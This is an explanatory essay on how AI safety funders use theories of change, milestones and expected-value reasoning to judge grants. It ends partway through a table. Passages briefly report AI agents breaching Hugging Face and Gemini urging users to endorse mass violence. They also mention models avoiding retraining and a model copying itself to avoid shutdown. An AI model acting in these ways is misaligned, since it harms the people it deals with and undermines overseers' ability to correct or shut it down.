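# Intermediate milestones and theories of change in AI safety grantmaking

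## What a theory of change is and why AI safety funders need milestones

A theory of change is an explicit argument for how an activity leads to a final goal, including the assumptions behind each step. Foundations, charities and aid agencies use theories of change to decide what to fund and later to judge whether the funding achieved what they had hoped. In AI safety grantmaking, the final goal is a lower probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model or a loss of human control over AI agents. Donors expect to put more than a billion dollars towards that goal in 2026, but they cannot observe whether any single grant changed the probability. Funders therefore use earlier events that they can observe as milestones, such as a research result, a trained researcher taking a job in the field, an AI developer publishing a safety policy,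 or a new law. They need a theory of change to connect these milestones to the risk.

### The parts of the chain

Evaluators divide the chain into standard parts. Inputs are the money, time and expertise that go into a project, and activities are the work that people do with them. Outputs are what the project itself produces, such as papers, briefings or courses. Outcomes are changes in what other people or institutions do, such as a legislature passing a bill. The final outcome is the change that ultimately matters. Each step also rests on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for one part to lead to the next and that the project mostly does not control. For example, a think tank's briefing may influence policy only if a minister reads it, which the think tank cannot guarantee.

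This way of laying out a project comes from foreign aid. In 1969 Leon Rosenberg, of the consultancy Fry Consultants, designed a "logical framework" for the US Agency for International Development (USAID). It is a one-page grid whose rows run from inputs through outputs and purpose to the wider goal, and whose columns record how to verify each row and which assumptions it depends on. The evaluation scholar Carol Weiss put more emphasis on the intermediate steps. In a 1995 essay on community programmes, she argued that every social programme rests on a theory, often unspoken, of why it should work, and that evaluators should write out the theory and check each link. The W. K. Kellogg Foundation then spread the practice among American charities with its *Logic Model Development Guide*, first issued in 1998. A logic model is a table or diagram of the theory of change, and the Kellogg version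 reads from left to right as a series of "if … then" statements.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 essay from the funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, opens with a case from the end of the Cold War that fits this scheme well. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. Two American foundations paid for a study of the danger. As a logic model, with the assumptions filled in, the story looks like this:

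| Part | What happened | What had to hold for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Grants from the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations | Specialists could produce a usable plan in time |
| Activity | A Prevention of Proliferation Task Force studied the Soviet arsenal | The study would find something that lawmakers could act on |
| Output | The report *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, by Ash Carter and others | Someone with power would hear the findings and believe them |
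| Outcome | Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar introduced a bill, and Congress funded the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program | The successor states would accept American help |
| Later outcome | By 2013 the programme had dismantled 7,616 warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites | Some of those weapons would otherwise have gone astray |
| Final outcome | A lower chance of an attack with a stolen Soviet weapon | |

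Turning the report into law depended on personal access. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter's team to brief the two senators shortly before publication. Carter stayed afterward to draft the bill with Senate aides. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and his colleagues built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks.

How much credit the foundations deserve depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Carter and William Perry recall, in a passage Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place. The grants may have produced the law, improved it, or brought it forward by some months, and there is no way to test which. The later links in the chain have the same problem, since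 the START treaty of July 1991 already obliged Moscow to cut its long-range forces.

Even the number of dismantled weapons is a stand-in for the programme's goal, which was to prevent an attack, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. The 7,616 warheads were a little over a quarter of the 1991 arsenal, but the danger lay in the few that might slip out of control. Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, estimated that if Moscow kept control of 99% of its weapons, as many as 250 could still be loose. We can't tell from the number of scrapped warheads whether any of those 250 were among them. In medicine, a measure that people can observe early and use in place of the final outcome is called a surrogate. The number of dismantled warheads is a strong surrogate because a warhead that no longer exists cannot be stolen, but AI safety funders rarely have one as strong.

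### The missing feedback

Funders of malaria nets use the same vocabulary but have far better information. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives running totals of 473.7 million nets funded and 852.7 million people protected. Those totals measure early steps in the causal chain. Randomised trials have tested the later steps, through to the final outcome of child deaths. Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler pooled these trials for a 2018 Cochrane review and found that treated nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17%. A donor can combine the number of nets with this result, adjust for local conditions, and defensibly estimate the number of lives saved. Because malaria returns every year, donors also have a chance to notice errors in the estimate.

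AI safety has no equivalent. The catastrophe that funders want to prevent has not occurred, so there is no base rate to compare against. In its extreme forms it would occur at most once, and by then it would be too late to learn which grants had been worth making. Years without a catastrophe are also very little evidence that the grants work. Suppose that all AI safety grants together cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 92% likely if the grants had this effect and about 90% likely if they had none.

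In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists the funder's biggest wins. He writes that its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. For AI safety, he writes that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field" from 2015 and supported researchers and organisations that went on to do important work in it. The global health claim is an estimate of a final outcome, while the AI safety claim covers only the existence of a field and the quality of its research.

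Smaller accidents provide some feedback. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes how OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its AI agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds. This is an outcome in the strict sense because a developer turned to an outside investigator that philanthropy had helped to build. It is still arguable whether the investigation makes a much larger failure less likely.

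Funders work with intermediate goals, which lie between a project's activities and the final outcome, such as stronger third-party auditing. A milestone is an observable, dated event that they take as a sign of progress towards such a goal. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, describe Coefficient's method as iterative: it tests different theories of change and adapts its strategy to what it learns. Funders can't test a theory of change against the final outcome, so they have to test it against milestones, and the test is only as good as the reasons for thinking that those milestones track the risk.

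### Who pays, and how much

Most AI safety funding comes from a few private sources. The figures below are from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are best guesses based on public information, and some dollars are counted twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | How it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn, for all catastrophic risks | Finds most grants through its own research |
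| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Takes no applications for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Seeks out projects on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pools donors, with a focus on Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Part-time recommenders advise its two funders |
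| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Evaluators advise several donors in frequent rounds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Moves quickly on urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Supports academic research |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Gives budgets to individual "regrantors" |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the money in the 2025 column, and most of its own money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its spending on technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger and Oehlsen divide its AI work into three categories: visibility into what AI systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and the capacity of the field's people and institutions. Coefficient Giving does not claim to know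 which of these matters most. "We don't have a single theory of change", Berger writes, and the funder supports a range of work that seems useful in many possible futures.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with Jaan Tallinn's money, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of the money it recommended in 2025 was for AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, announced in August 2026 that it was closing and would spend most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons.

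Governments and companies contribute too, often together. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Some developers offer services instead of money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service. Companies also do a great deal of safety research in-house, but Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* gives the usual argument for philanthropic funding. The benefits of basic safety science are diffuse and slow to arrive, so firms have weaker reasons to invest in it than in better products.

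Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces three routes from its stock to charity. A company-owned Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price, though the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Little of this can move right away. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November.

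No one has said how much will go to AI safety, either. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund and plans to keep much of its own safety research in-house. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found global health and animal charities preparing for the same donors. But even a small share would change the field. Berger told the news site Semafor in September that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. One per cent of that would match everything Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

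The amount of new money rises and falls with the value of the companies whose products the grants are meant to make safer. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI developers are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to such a fall. There are also too few people to spend the money. Manifund puts Coefficient's AI safety staff at the equivalent of 75 full-time employees for a budget of up to $1 billion, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. Grantmakers this stretched cannot study every project in depth, and new donors will often know the research less well than they do, so both groups will rely on signs of progress that an outsider can understand.

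### Hits-based giving

Many of these funders also expect most of their grants to fail. Hits-based giving is the practice of accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in a 2016 essay, modeling it on venture capital, where one investment can repay all the others. For example, ten grants of $1 million that each produce 5 units of benefit yield 50 units. If nine of them produce nothing and the tenth produces 100, the funder has done twice as well. This works only if the failures are harmless. Funders of AI policy cannot assume this, because reaching a policy goal might raise the risk instead of lowering it. Open Philanthropy cited hits-based giving when it conceded that it might never fund anything in AI governance as consequential as the work behind the Nunn–Lugar law.

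Coefficient's favourite example in AI is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for safety researchers. Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a side project run by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 scholars per cohort. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives a similar example, the research group Timaeus, which started on $143,000 from four people in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund reasons that, since giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of its programme.

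That inference is sound for a venture capitalist, who learns which investment paid off when somebody buys the company, but it is much weaker here. The success in the Timaeus story is a larger grant from another funder. That grant is a good milestone, since Coefficient presumably looked hard before paying, but it is still a judgement about the future by people who cannot see the final outcome either. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total. One real success among them could justify the whole sum, but Timaeus could be that success only if its research eventually makes AI safer and the group would not have found its first $143,000 elsewhere.

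Hits-based funders also can't treat a high failure rate as a warning, as other funders can. When most of a malaria charity's projects fail, its donors know something is wrong. A hits-based AI safety portfolio will consist mostly of failures, possibly for many years, whether or not it is working. To tell the difference, a funder has to say beforehand what a hit would look like and how much it would lower the risk.

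## How a chain from grant to reduced risk is written and valued

To say beforehand how much a hit would lower the risk, a funder needs two estimates: how much the grant changes the chance of reaching the milestone, and how much the milestone changes the chance of a catastrophe. Write p₁ for the probability of the milestone with the grant and p₀ for its probability without it. Write r₁ for the probability of catastrophe if the milestone happens and r₀ if it doesn't. Then:

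Expected reduction in risk = (p₁ − p₀) × (r₀ − r₁)

The product above is the difference between the probability of catastrophe with the grant and without it. With the grant, that probability is p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀, and without it, p₀ replaces p₁.

The subtraction works only if r₁ and r₀ are the same in both worlds, which means the grant can affect the risk only through the milestone. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, and real grants seldom satisfy it exactly. A campaign for a law also trains people, who may do useful work elsewhere even if the bill fails. It might also make AI safety a partisan issue, which Berger and Oehlsen want to avoid because they think US safety policy needs support from both parties. A careful funder estimates such side effects separately and adds them to the total.

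The second factor also has to be causal. A country that passes a strict AI law probably had cautious politicians to begin with, and might have been safer than other countries even without the law. A funder who simply compares countries with and without such laws will credit the law with some of the safety that came from that caution.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a $2 million grant pays for a campaign that raises a law's chance of passing from 10% to 14%. If the law passes, there is a 60% chance that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, a 20% chance that it raises it by 0.2 points, and a 20% chance that it does nothing. On average, the law lowers the risk by (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.26 points. The grant adds 4 points to the law's chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 0.04 × 0.26, or about 0.01 percentage points, which is roughly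 a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A side effect that raised the risk by the same amount would cancel this benefit.

Even with the grant, the law fails 86% of the time. In 10 of every 14 cases where it passes, it would have passed anyway. If the law passes, the chance that the grant made the difference is therefore 4 in 14, or 29%, assuming the campaign never blocks a law that would otherwise have passed.

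The economist Charles Jones estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. The example grant spends $2 million to lower the risk of catastrophe by one chance in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the value scales in proportion, that reduction is worth about $1,000 per person, or some $350 billion across the United States alone. The grant would still be worth more than it cost if its true effect were a hundred thousand times smaller. Almost any grant with a positive expected effect passes this test, so the test can't help a funder choose between them. The formula is more useful for comparing how much grants reduce risk per dollar.

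Such comparisons depend on guesses, and some funding appeals give only one of the two factors. The campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. Its proposal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, also estimates a 30% chance of success for $500 million a year. A critic pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". Even if they are right, a donor would still need to know the chance of a ban without the money and how much a ban would lower the risk. If a ban has almost no chance without the money, the estimates imply steeply diminishing returns, because the first $50 million a year buys 10 percentage points and the next $450 million buys 20, less than a quarter as much per dollar.

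### When reaching the goal could make things worse

In the invented example, the law had a one in five chance of raising the risk. Doubt about whether reaching a goal would lower the risk or raise it is called sign uncertainty. In 2020, Open Philanthropy described it as a particular problem in AI governance and gave tighter regulation in the United States and Europe as an example. Stricter rules might reduce catastrophic risks there, or they might allow countries with lower safety standards to take the lead. Faster AI development raised the same doubt, because it might ease political conflict through economic growth but would leave less time to make the technology safe.

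Open Philanthropy illustrated the cost with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each:

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 units | Chance of −100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless if it fails | 60% | 40% | none | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Might do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of a large success, but the one that might backfire is worth half as much, which may put it below the funder's threshold for benefit per dollar.

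Open Philanthropy's example assumes that the worst outcome is no larger than the best one. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) question that kind of symmetry in *Counterproductive altruism*. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, often argue that a few interventions do vastly more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that the same arguments may apply to harm, so a few interventions could do vastly more damage than the rest. If the possible harm in the example were 200 units instead of 100, the risky grant would be worth nothing on average, even though it would still be twice as likely to help as to hurt.

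When it is unclear whether a grant would help or harm, finding out can be worth as much as making the grant. Suppose a study could show in advance whether the risky grant would backfire. The funder would cancel the grant in the harmful cases, raising its expected value from 20 units to 40, so the study would be worth as much as the grant. In the law example, where the possible harm is small, the same knowledge would add only about 15% to the expected value. This gives some support to Open Philanthropy's 2020 decision to put research into which goals would help at the top of its AI governance priorities.

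Funders eventually have to act without certainty. Berger and Oehlsen quote the 2020 doubts about regulation at length, but the work they now find valuable includes proposals such as California's SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Funders still disagree about which goals are good. Setting a milestone doesn't settle whether reaching it would reduce or increase risk, so a funder who counts laws passed will count harmful ones as successes too.

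### Longer chains

Most theories of change have more than one step between the grant and the reduced risk. A hypothetical chain might have five steps: a grantee builds a good test for dangerous abilities, a regulator adopts it, the test catches a dangerous model, the developer fixes the problem, and the fix prevents a catastrophe. If the first step has a 60% chance of following from the grant, and each later step has a 60% chance of happening if the previous one does, the whole chain has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of success. With ten such steps, the chance would be 0.6%.

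People who don't multiply the probabilities of the steps tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will succeed. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time. The other paid out if one draw from a half-red bag was red. Most chose the seven draws, which succeed only 48% of the time. Each draw was likely to succeed, and they did not allow enough for needing all seven.

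Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, thinks multiplying the probabilities of stages does more harm than good, and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them. By Silver's method, the chance of clearing the last two was 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

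Yudkowsky finds three errors in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People judge each stage's probability as things stand today, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid assigning high probabilities such as 95%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

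Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies as an extreme case. Kaufman answered that he had conditioned each stage on the ones before it. He had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also asked for more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, because a single surprising election is weak evidence against a method.

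A later case with better numbers gives some support to Yudkowsky's view. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put a six-step argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 to a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Multiplying the group's median for each step gives about 0.2%, but its median for all six steps together was 1%. Some of this fivefold gap may come from using medians, since the medians for the separate steps don't have to multiply to the median for all six.

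Correlation between steps can make the five-step chain much more likely to succeed. Suppose every step depends on whether governments are taking AI risk seriously. Half the time they are, and each step has a 90% chance. The other half they aren't, and each step has a 30% chance. Each step still averages 60%, but the whole chain succeeds about 30% of the time, almost four times the 8% that comes from multiplying 60% by itself for all five steps. Multiplication gives the right answer if the funder replaces the constant 60% with each step's chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. The first step has a 60% chance. If it succeeds, governments are more likely to be receptive, so the second step has a 75% chance, and by the fifth the figure is 89%. The five conditional probabilities multiply to about 30%.

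Other routes to the goal affect a forecast and a grant's value differently. If a second, independent route also has an 8% chance of success, the goal becomes nearly twice as likely, at 15%, so a forecaster who left that route out would be badly wrong. But if that route doesn't depend on the grant, it slightly reduces the grant's contribution, from 7.8 percentage points to 7.2, because both routes will sometimes succeed and the grant will then have made no difference. Other routes add to the grant's value only if the grant itself opens them, for example if a regulator hires the people who built the test.

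The same reasoning applies at every link. If a regulator has a 60% chance of adopting a good test when the grantee builds one, and a 30% chance of adopting an equally good one when the grantee doesn't, the grantee's work adds 30 percentage points at that step. If the same were true of all five steps, the grant would raise the chance of the final result by only about 0.24 percentage points. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of whether a goal will be reached at all, but a much weaker reason to distrust low estimates of how much a funder contributed to reaching it.

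### What reaching a milestone teaches

A milestone is an intended step towards lower risk, but it is also evidence about whether the theory of change is right. It is stronger evidence if the milestone would have been unlikely had the theory been wrong.

Suppose a funder thinks a theory is 50% likely to be right. The milestone, such as officials attending a workshop on AI audits, has an 80% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. Out of 100 cases, the theory is right in 50, and 40 of those reach the milestone. It is wrong in the other 50, and 35 of those reach it too. The theory is therefore right in 40 of the 75 cases that reach the milestone, so reaching it should raise the funder's belief from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the milestone still has an 80% chance if the theory is right but only a 20% chance if it is wrong, such as a regulator delaying a model's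 release because of an audit. Then only 10 of the cases in which the theory is wrong reach the milestone. The theory is right in 40 of the 50 cases that reach it, and belief should rise to 80%.

Reaching ten of the weaker milestones provides about as much evidence as reaching one of the stronger kind, if the ten are independent. But in practice, ten workshops run by the same well-liked staff will succeed or fail together. Missing a weak milestone is more informative than reaching it. If the officials don't come, belief in the theory should fall to 40%, a bigger change than the rise to 53% if they do.

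It is hard to estimate how likely the event would be if the theory were wrong. Medicine has statistical tests for how well a proxy tracks the final outcome, but they need trials that measured both. AI safety funders have to rely on judgement, which some researchers have tried to measure. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. After a first round of filtering, eight superforecasters estimated how likely the remaining events were and how each would shift their forecast of extinction.

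McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate how much of the uncertainty about extinction each question would remove on average, where 100% would settle the matter. On the same scale, the invented workshop removes about 1% of the uncertainty about the theory and the delayed release about 28%. The best real question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3%. The next best, whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting or their bank accounts, scored 3.6%. A popular question from existing forecasting sites, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.3%.

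The two highest-scoring events were disasters, which grantees cannot offer as milestones. The ranking also comes from only eight people, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%. More worried experts tended to learn more from questions about alignment. The study measured what an event would signal, not what it would cause, so a high score does not mean that causing or preventing the event would change the risk by a matching amount.

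In an earlier project, the same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023 to look for events by 2030 that would change their views. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20%, and the sceptics' at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, for instance by an outside tester finding that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If no such finding came by 2030, the worried group expected to become less worried. Two funders with views this far apart could pay for the same research, agree that it had reached its milestone, and learn different things from it.

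### Telling a good grantee from a good theory

Evaluators distinguish between implementation failure, in which a project doesn't deliver what it promised, and theory failure, in which it delivers but the expected change doesn't follow. A competent team will usually publish its paper on time whether or not the paper will ever make AI safer, so a funder can learn a good deal about the team from a met deadline but almost nothing about the theory.

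*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $200,000 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, to Apart Research for a six-month effort to measure how well AI models manipulate people. Apart was to produce metrics for the European Union's AI Office before the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Delivering usable metrics on time would be evidence of Apart's competence, while evidence for the grant's theory of change would be the office using those metrics to make a developer change a model.

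Another grantee, FAR.AI, already had some evidence of that second kind. In earlier tests, it had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This supports the claim that outside testing can change a developer's behaviour, at least when the fault is embarrassing and fixable. The claim that such changes lower the chance of catastrophe still rests on argument.

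The two kinds of evidence are harder to separate for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Founders Pledge gave it $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the UK's work on AI safety, including its AI Security Institute. The think tank had already placed stories in *The Times* and the *Financial Times*, which is a sign of skill. The outcome that matters is whether the institute survives, but it could survive for many reasons unrelated to newspaper coverage.

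Evidence of a grantee's competence is important for interpreting later failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the theory has a 50% chance of being right and the grantee has an independent 50% chance of being competent. The hoped-for outcome has an 80% chance of happening if both are true and a 10% chance otherwise. If it doesn't happen, the funder's belief in the theory should fall from 50% to 38%, because the grantee may have done the work badly. If the funder already knows from earlier milestones that the work was good, the same failure should lower that belief from 50% to 18%.

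## How funders choose which intermediate goals to support

Funders can choose intermediate goals by planning backward or forward. To plan backward, they start from a picture of success, such as a world that has built very powerful AI without a catastrophe, and work out what would have to come before it, step by step, until they reach something a grant could fund. To plan forward, they start from the people, ideas and political openings that exist today and work out which of them would lower the risk most if they had more money.

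### Backward and forward

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, plans backward from "Plan A", a strong and well-enforced international agreement to slow AI development. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries about as hard as it does now and at 7% under Plan A, though he has since raised the second figure to about 19%. Governments will sign and enforce such an agreement only if the people who run them believe in the danger. The author guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Donors can therefore work toward Plan A now by paying people to hold those conversations.

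The figures at the top of this chain are one forecaster's judgement of how two entire scenarios compare. A donor would still have to guess how far another year of meetings would move us from one scenario towards the other.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was closer to forward planning. It named six broad areas, including law, company policy and international governance, and left applicants to propose the projects. Coefficient usually preferred to give new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for a year or two, and to consider renewal once there was more evidence of success. Relying on applicants' proposals keeps a funder's plans close to what people can do, but the funder will find only projects that somebody has thought to propose. Coefficient closed the call in January 2026 and moved staff time towards looking for critical gaps itself.

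Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of new organisations, combines the two directions. Its picture of success comes from other dangerous industries. Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Coefficient infers that AI needs its own institutions and is looking for people to build them. The analogy helpfully provides goals without requiring a forecast of how AI will develop. It is weaker in one respect, because aviation got most of its safety rules after a string of crashes that investigators could study, and AI safety funders cannot wait for similar accidents.

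### The shortage of clear goals

By 2020, Open Philanthropy had looked for intermediate goals to plan towards and found very few. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, wrote that year that it had no concrete list of goals it was confident in, because its expectations about their long-run effects kept changing. Uncertainty about whether a goal would do more good than harm was often enough to rule it out.

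In 2021 Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks, each of which made the others worse. Very few people shared the longtermist motive behind these grants, which gives great weight to the far future. He estimated that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world, and far fewer with the skills for AI governance. Open Philanthropy therefore gave most of its AI governance money to people with other motives. That can work well if the funder knows which goals to pay them to pursue, but Open Philanthropy mostly didn't know. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other veterans of the field, and they could not agree even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. Research might have settled some of these questions, but it was hard to define helpful projects for researchers who were not themselves thinking about the far future.

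With so little agreement on goals, Open Philanthropy spread its AI governance grants across four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| Research on how AI may develop and which goals would help | Grants to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance |
| Research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to trust | Studies of how to gain high assurance that an AI system is safe |
| Building the field | Scholarships and career advice |
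| Training and advice for governments and companies | Grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff |

Only the funding in the second row depends on particular goals being right. The rest goes to knowledge, people and institutions that could be useful whichever goals turn out to be right. Berger and Oehlsen add that grantees had substantial freedom to choose their approach, and that many disagreed about the risks and the remedies, which the funder welcomed.

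Muehlhauser gave individuals similar advice. He suggested building skills and credibility for a future "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions about AI. He guessed that this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. A funder using this strategy spends money now to be able to act later. The strategy works only if the right goals become clear before the important decisions, and if the people the funder has trained then choose well.

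A reader who had helped governments with long-term decisions replied that Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. The reader thought that hardly anyone had tried to set intermediate goals and that the work was quite tractable. Other fields list plausible goals, write scenarios, test assumptions and run tabletop exercises, but the reader had seen very little of this in AI governance, and people at several AI governance research centres had said that nobody was doing it. The reader also proposed the goal that key decision-makers should be well equipped to make good choices at crunch time, and derived policies from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

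Muehlhauser said that a fair amount of work on identifying intermediate goals had been done over the years, mostly unpublished, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already like its conclusions. Even the goal of better-informed government lacked consensus support, often because people doubted it would matter much. Agreeing on goals is harder than listing them, but leaving the work unpublished may also have made it less persuasive, because outsiders could not check it or build on it.

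### Polling the specialists

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a more systematic attempt, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The think tank invited 229 people it had reason to think knew the field in October and November 2022, and 107 responded. The survey asked about goals narrower than reducing the risk of an AI accident but broader than a particular intervention. A comparable goal in global health would be developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

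Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and could suggest others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They then described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could get through that change with lasting good results. A funder can in principle use these answers to see whether people favour different goals because they expect different futures.

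Rethink Priorities shared its summary of the survey results in an online folder, first with people who requested access and later with anyone who had the link. It asked readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The public description covers the survey's design and response but doesn't include scores for the 53 goals.

A survey like this is useful mainly for mapping disagreement. If half the respondents think a goal is excellent and half think it is dangerous, its average score could match that of a goal everyone finds harmless and pointless, yet a funder should treat the two very differently. The respondents also came from much the same small community that Muehlhauser had already found divided, so even a strong majority could reflect shared assumptions.

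One critic objected to the whole method, arguing that asking people to rate a list is a poor way to discover valuable goals that nobody had thought of. The critic proposed instead reasoning backward from an end such as not dying to AI, looking for the main barriers, attacking the resulting ideas, and gathering information on the available options. The critic accepted that surveys can create common knowledge of what everyone thinks.

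This criticism is fair for the 53 ratings, but less so for the questions on theories of victory and missing goals, which invited respondents to do some of that reasoning. Reasoning backward doesn't remove the disagreement either. Two people can start from the same end state and derive opposite goals if one thinks faster AI progress is safer and the other thinks it is more dangerous. A poll at least shows how many people hold each view.

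### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

By April 2023 Muehlhauser had become confident enough to publish twelve tentative ideas for US AI policy. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen explained why the funder now saw more to do than in its early years. AI had advanced quickly, and the heads of leading developers had said that reducing the risk of catastrophe should be a global priority. Researchers could also study some long-predicted problems directly, such as models that behave strategically to avoid retraining. Berger and Oehlsen give examples for each of the funder's three categories:

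| Heading | What it is for | Examples they find valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowing what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Tests for sabotage, hacking and dangerous biology; forecasts; journalism |
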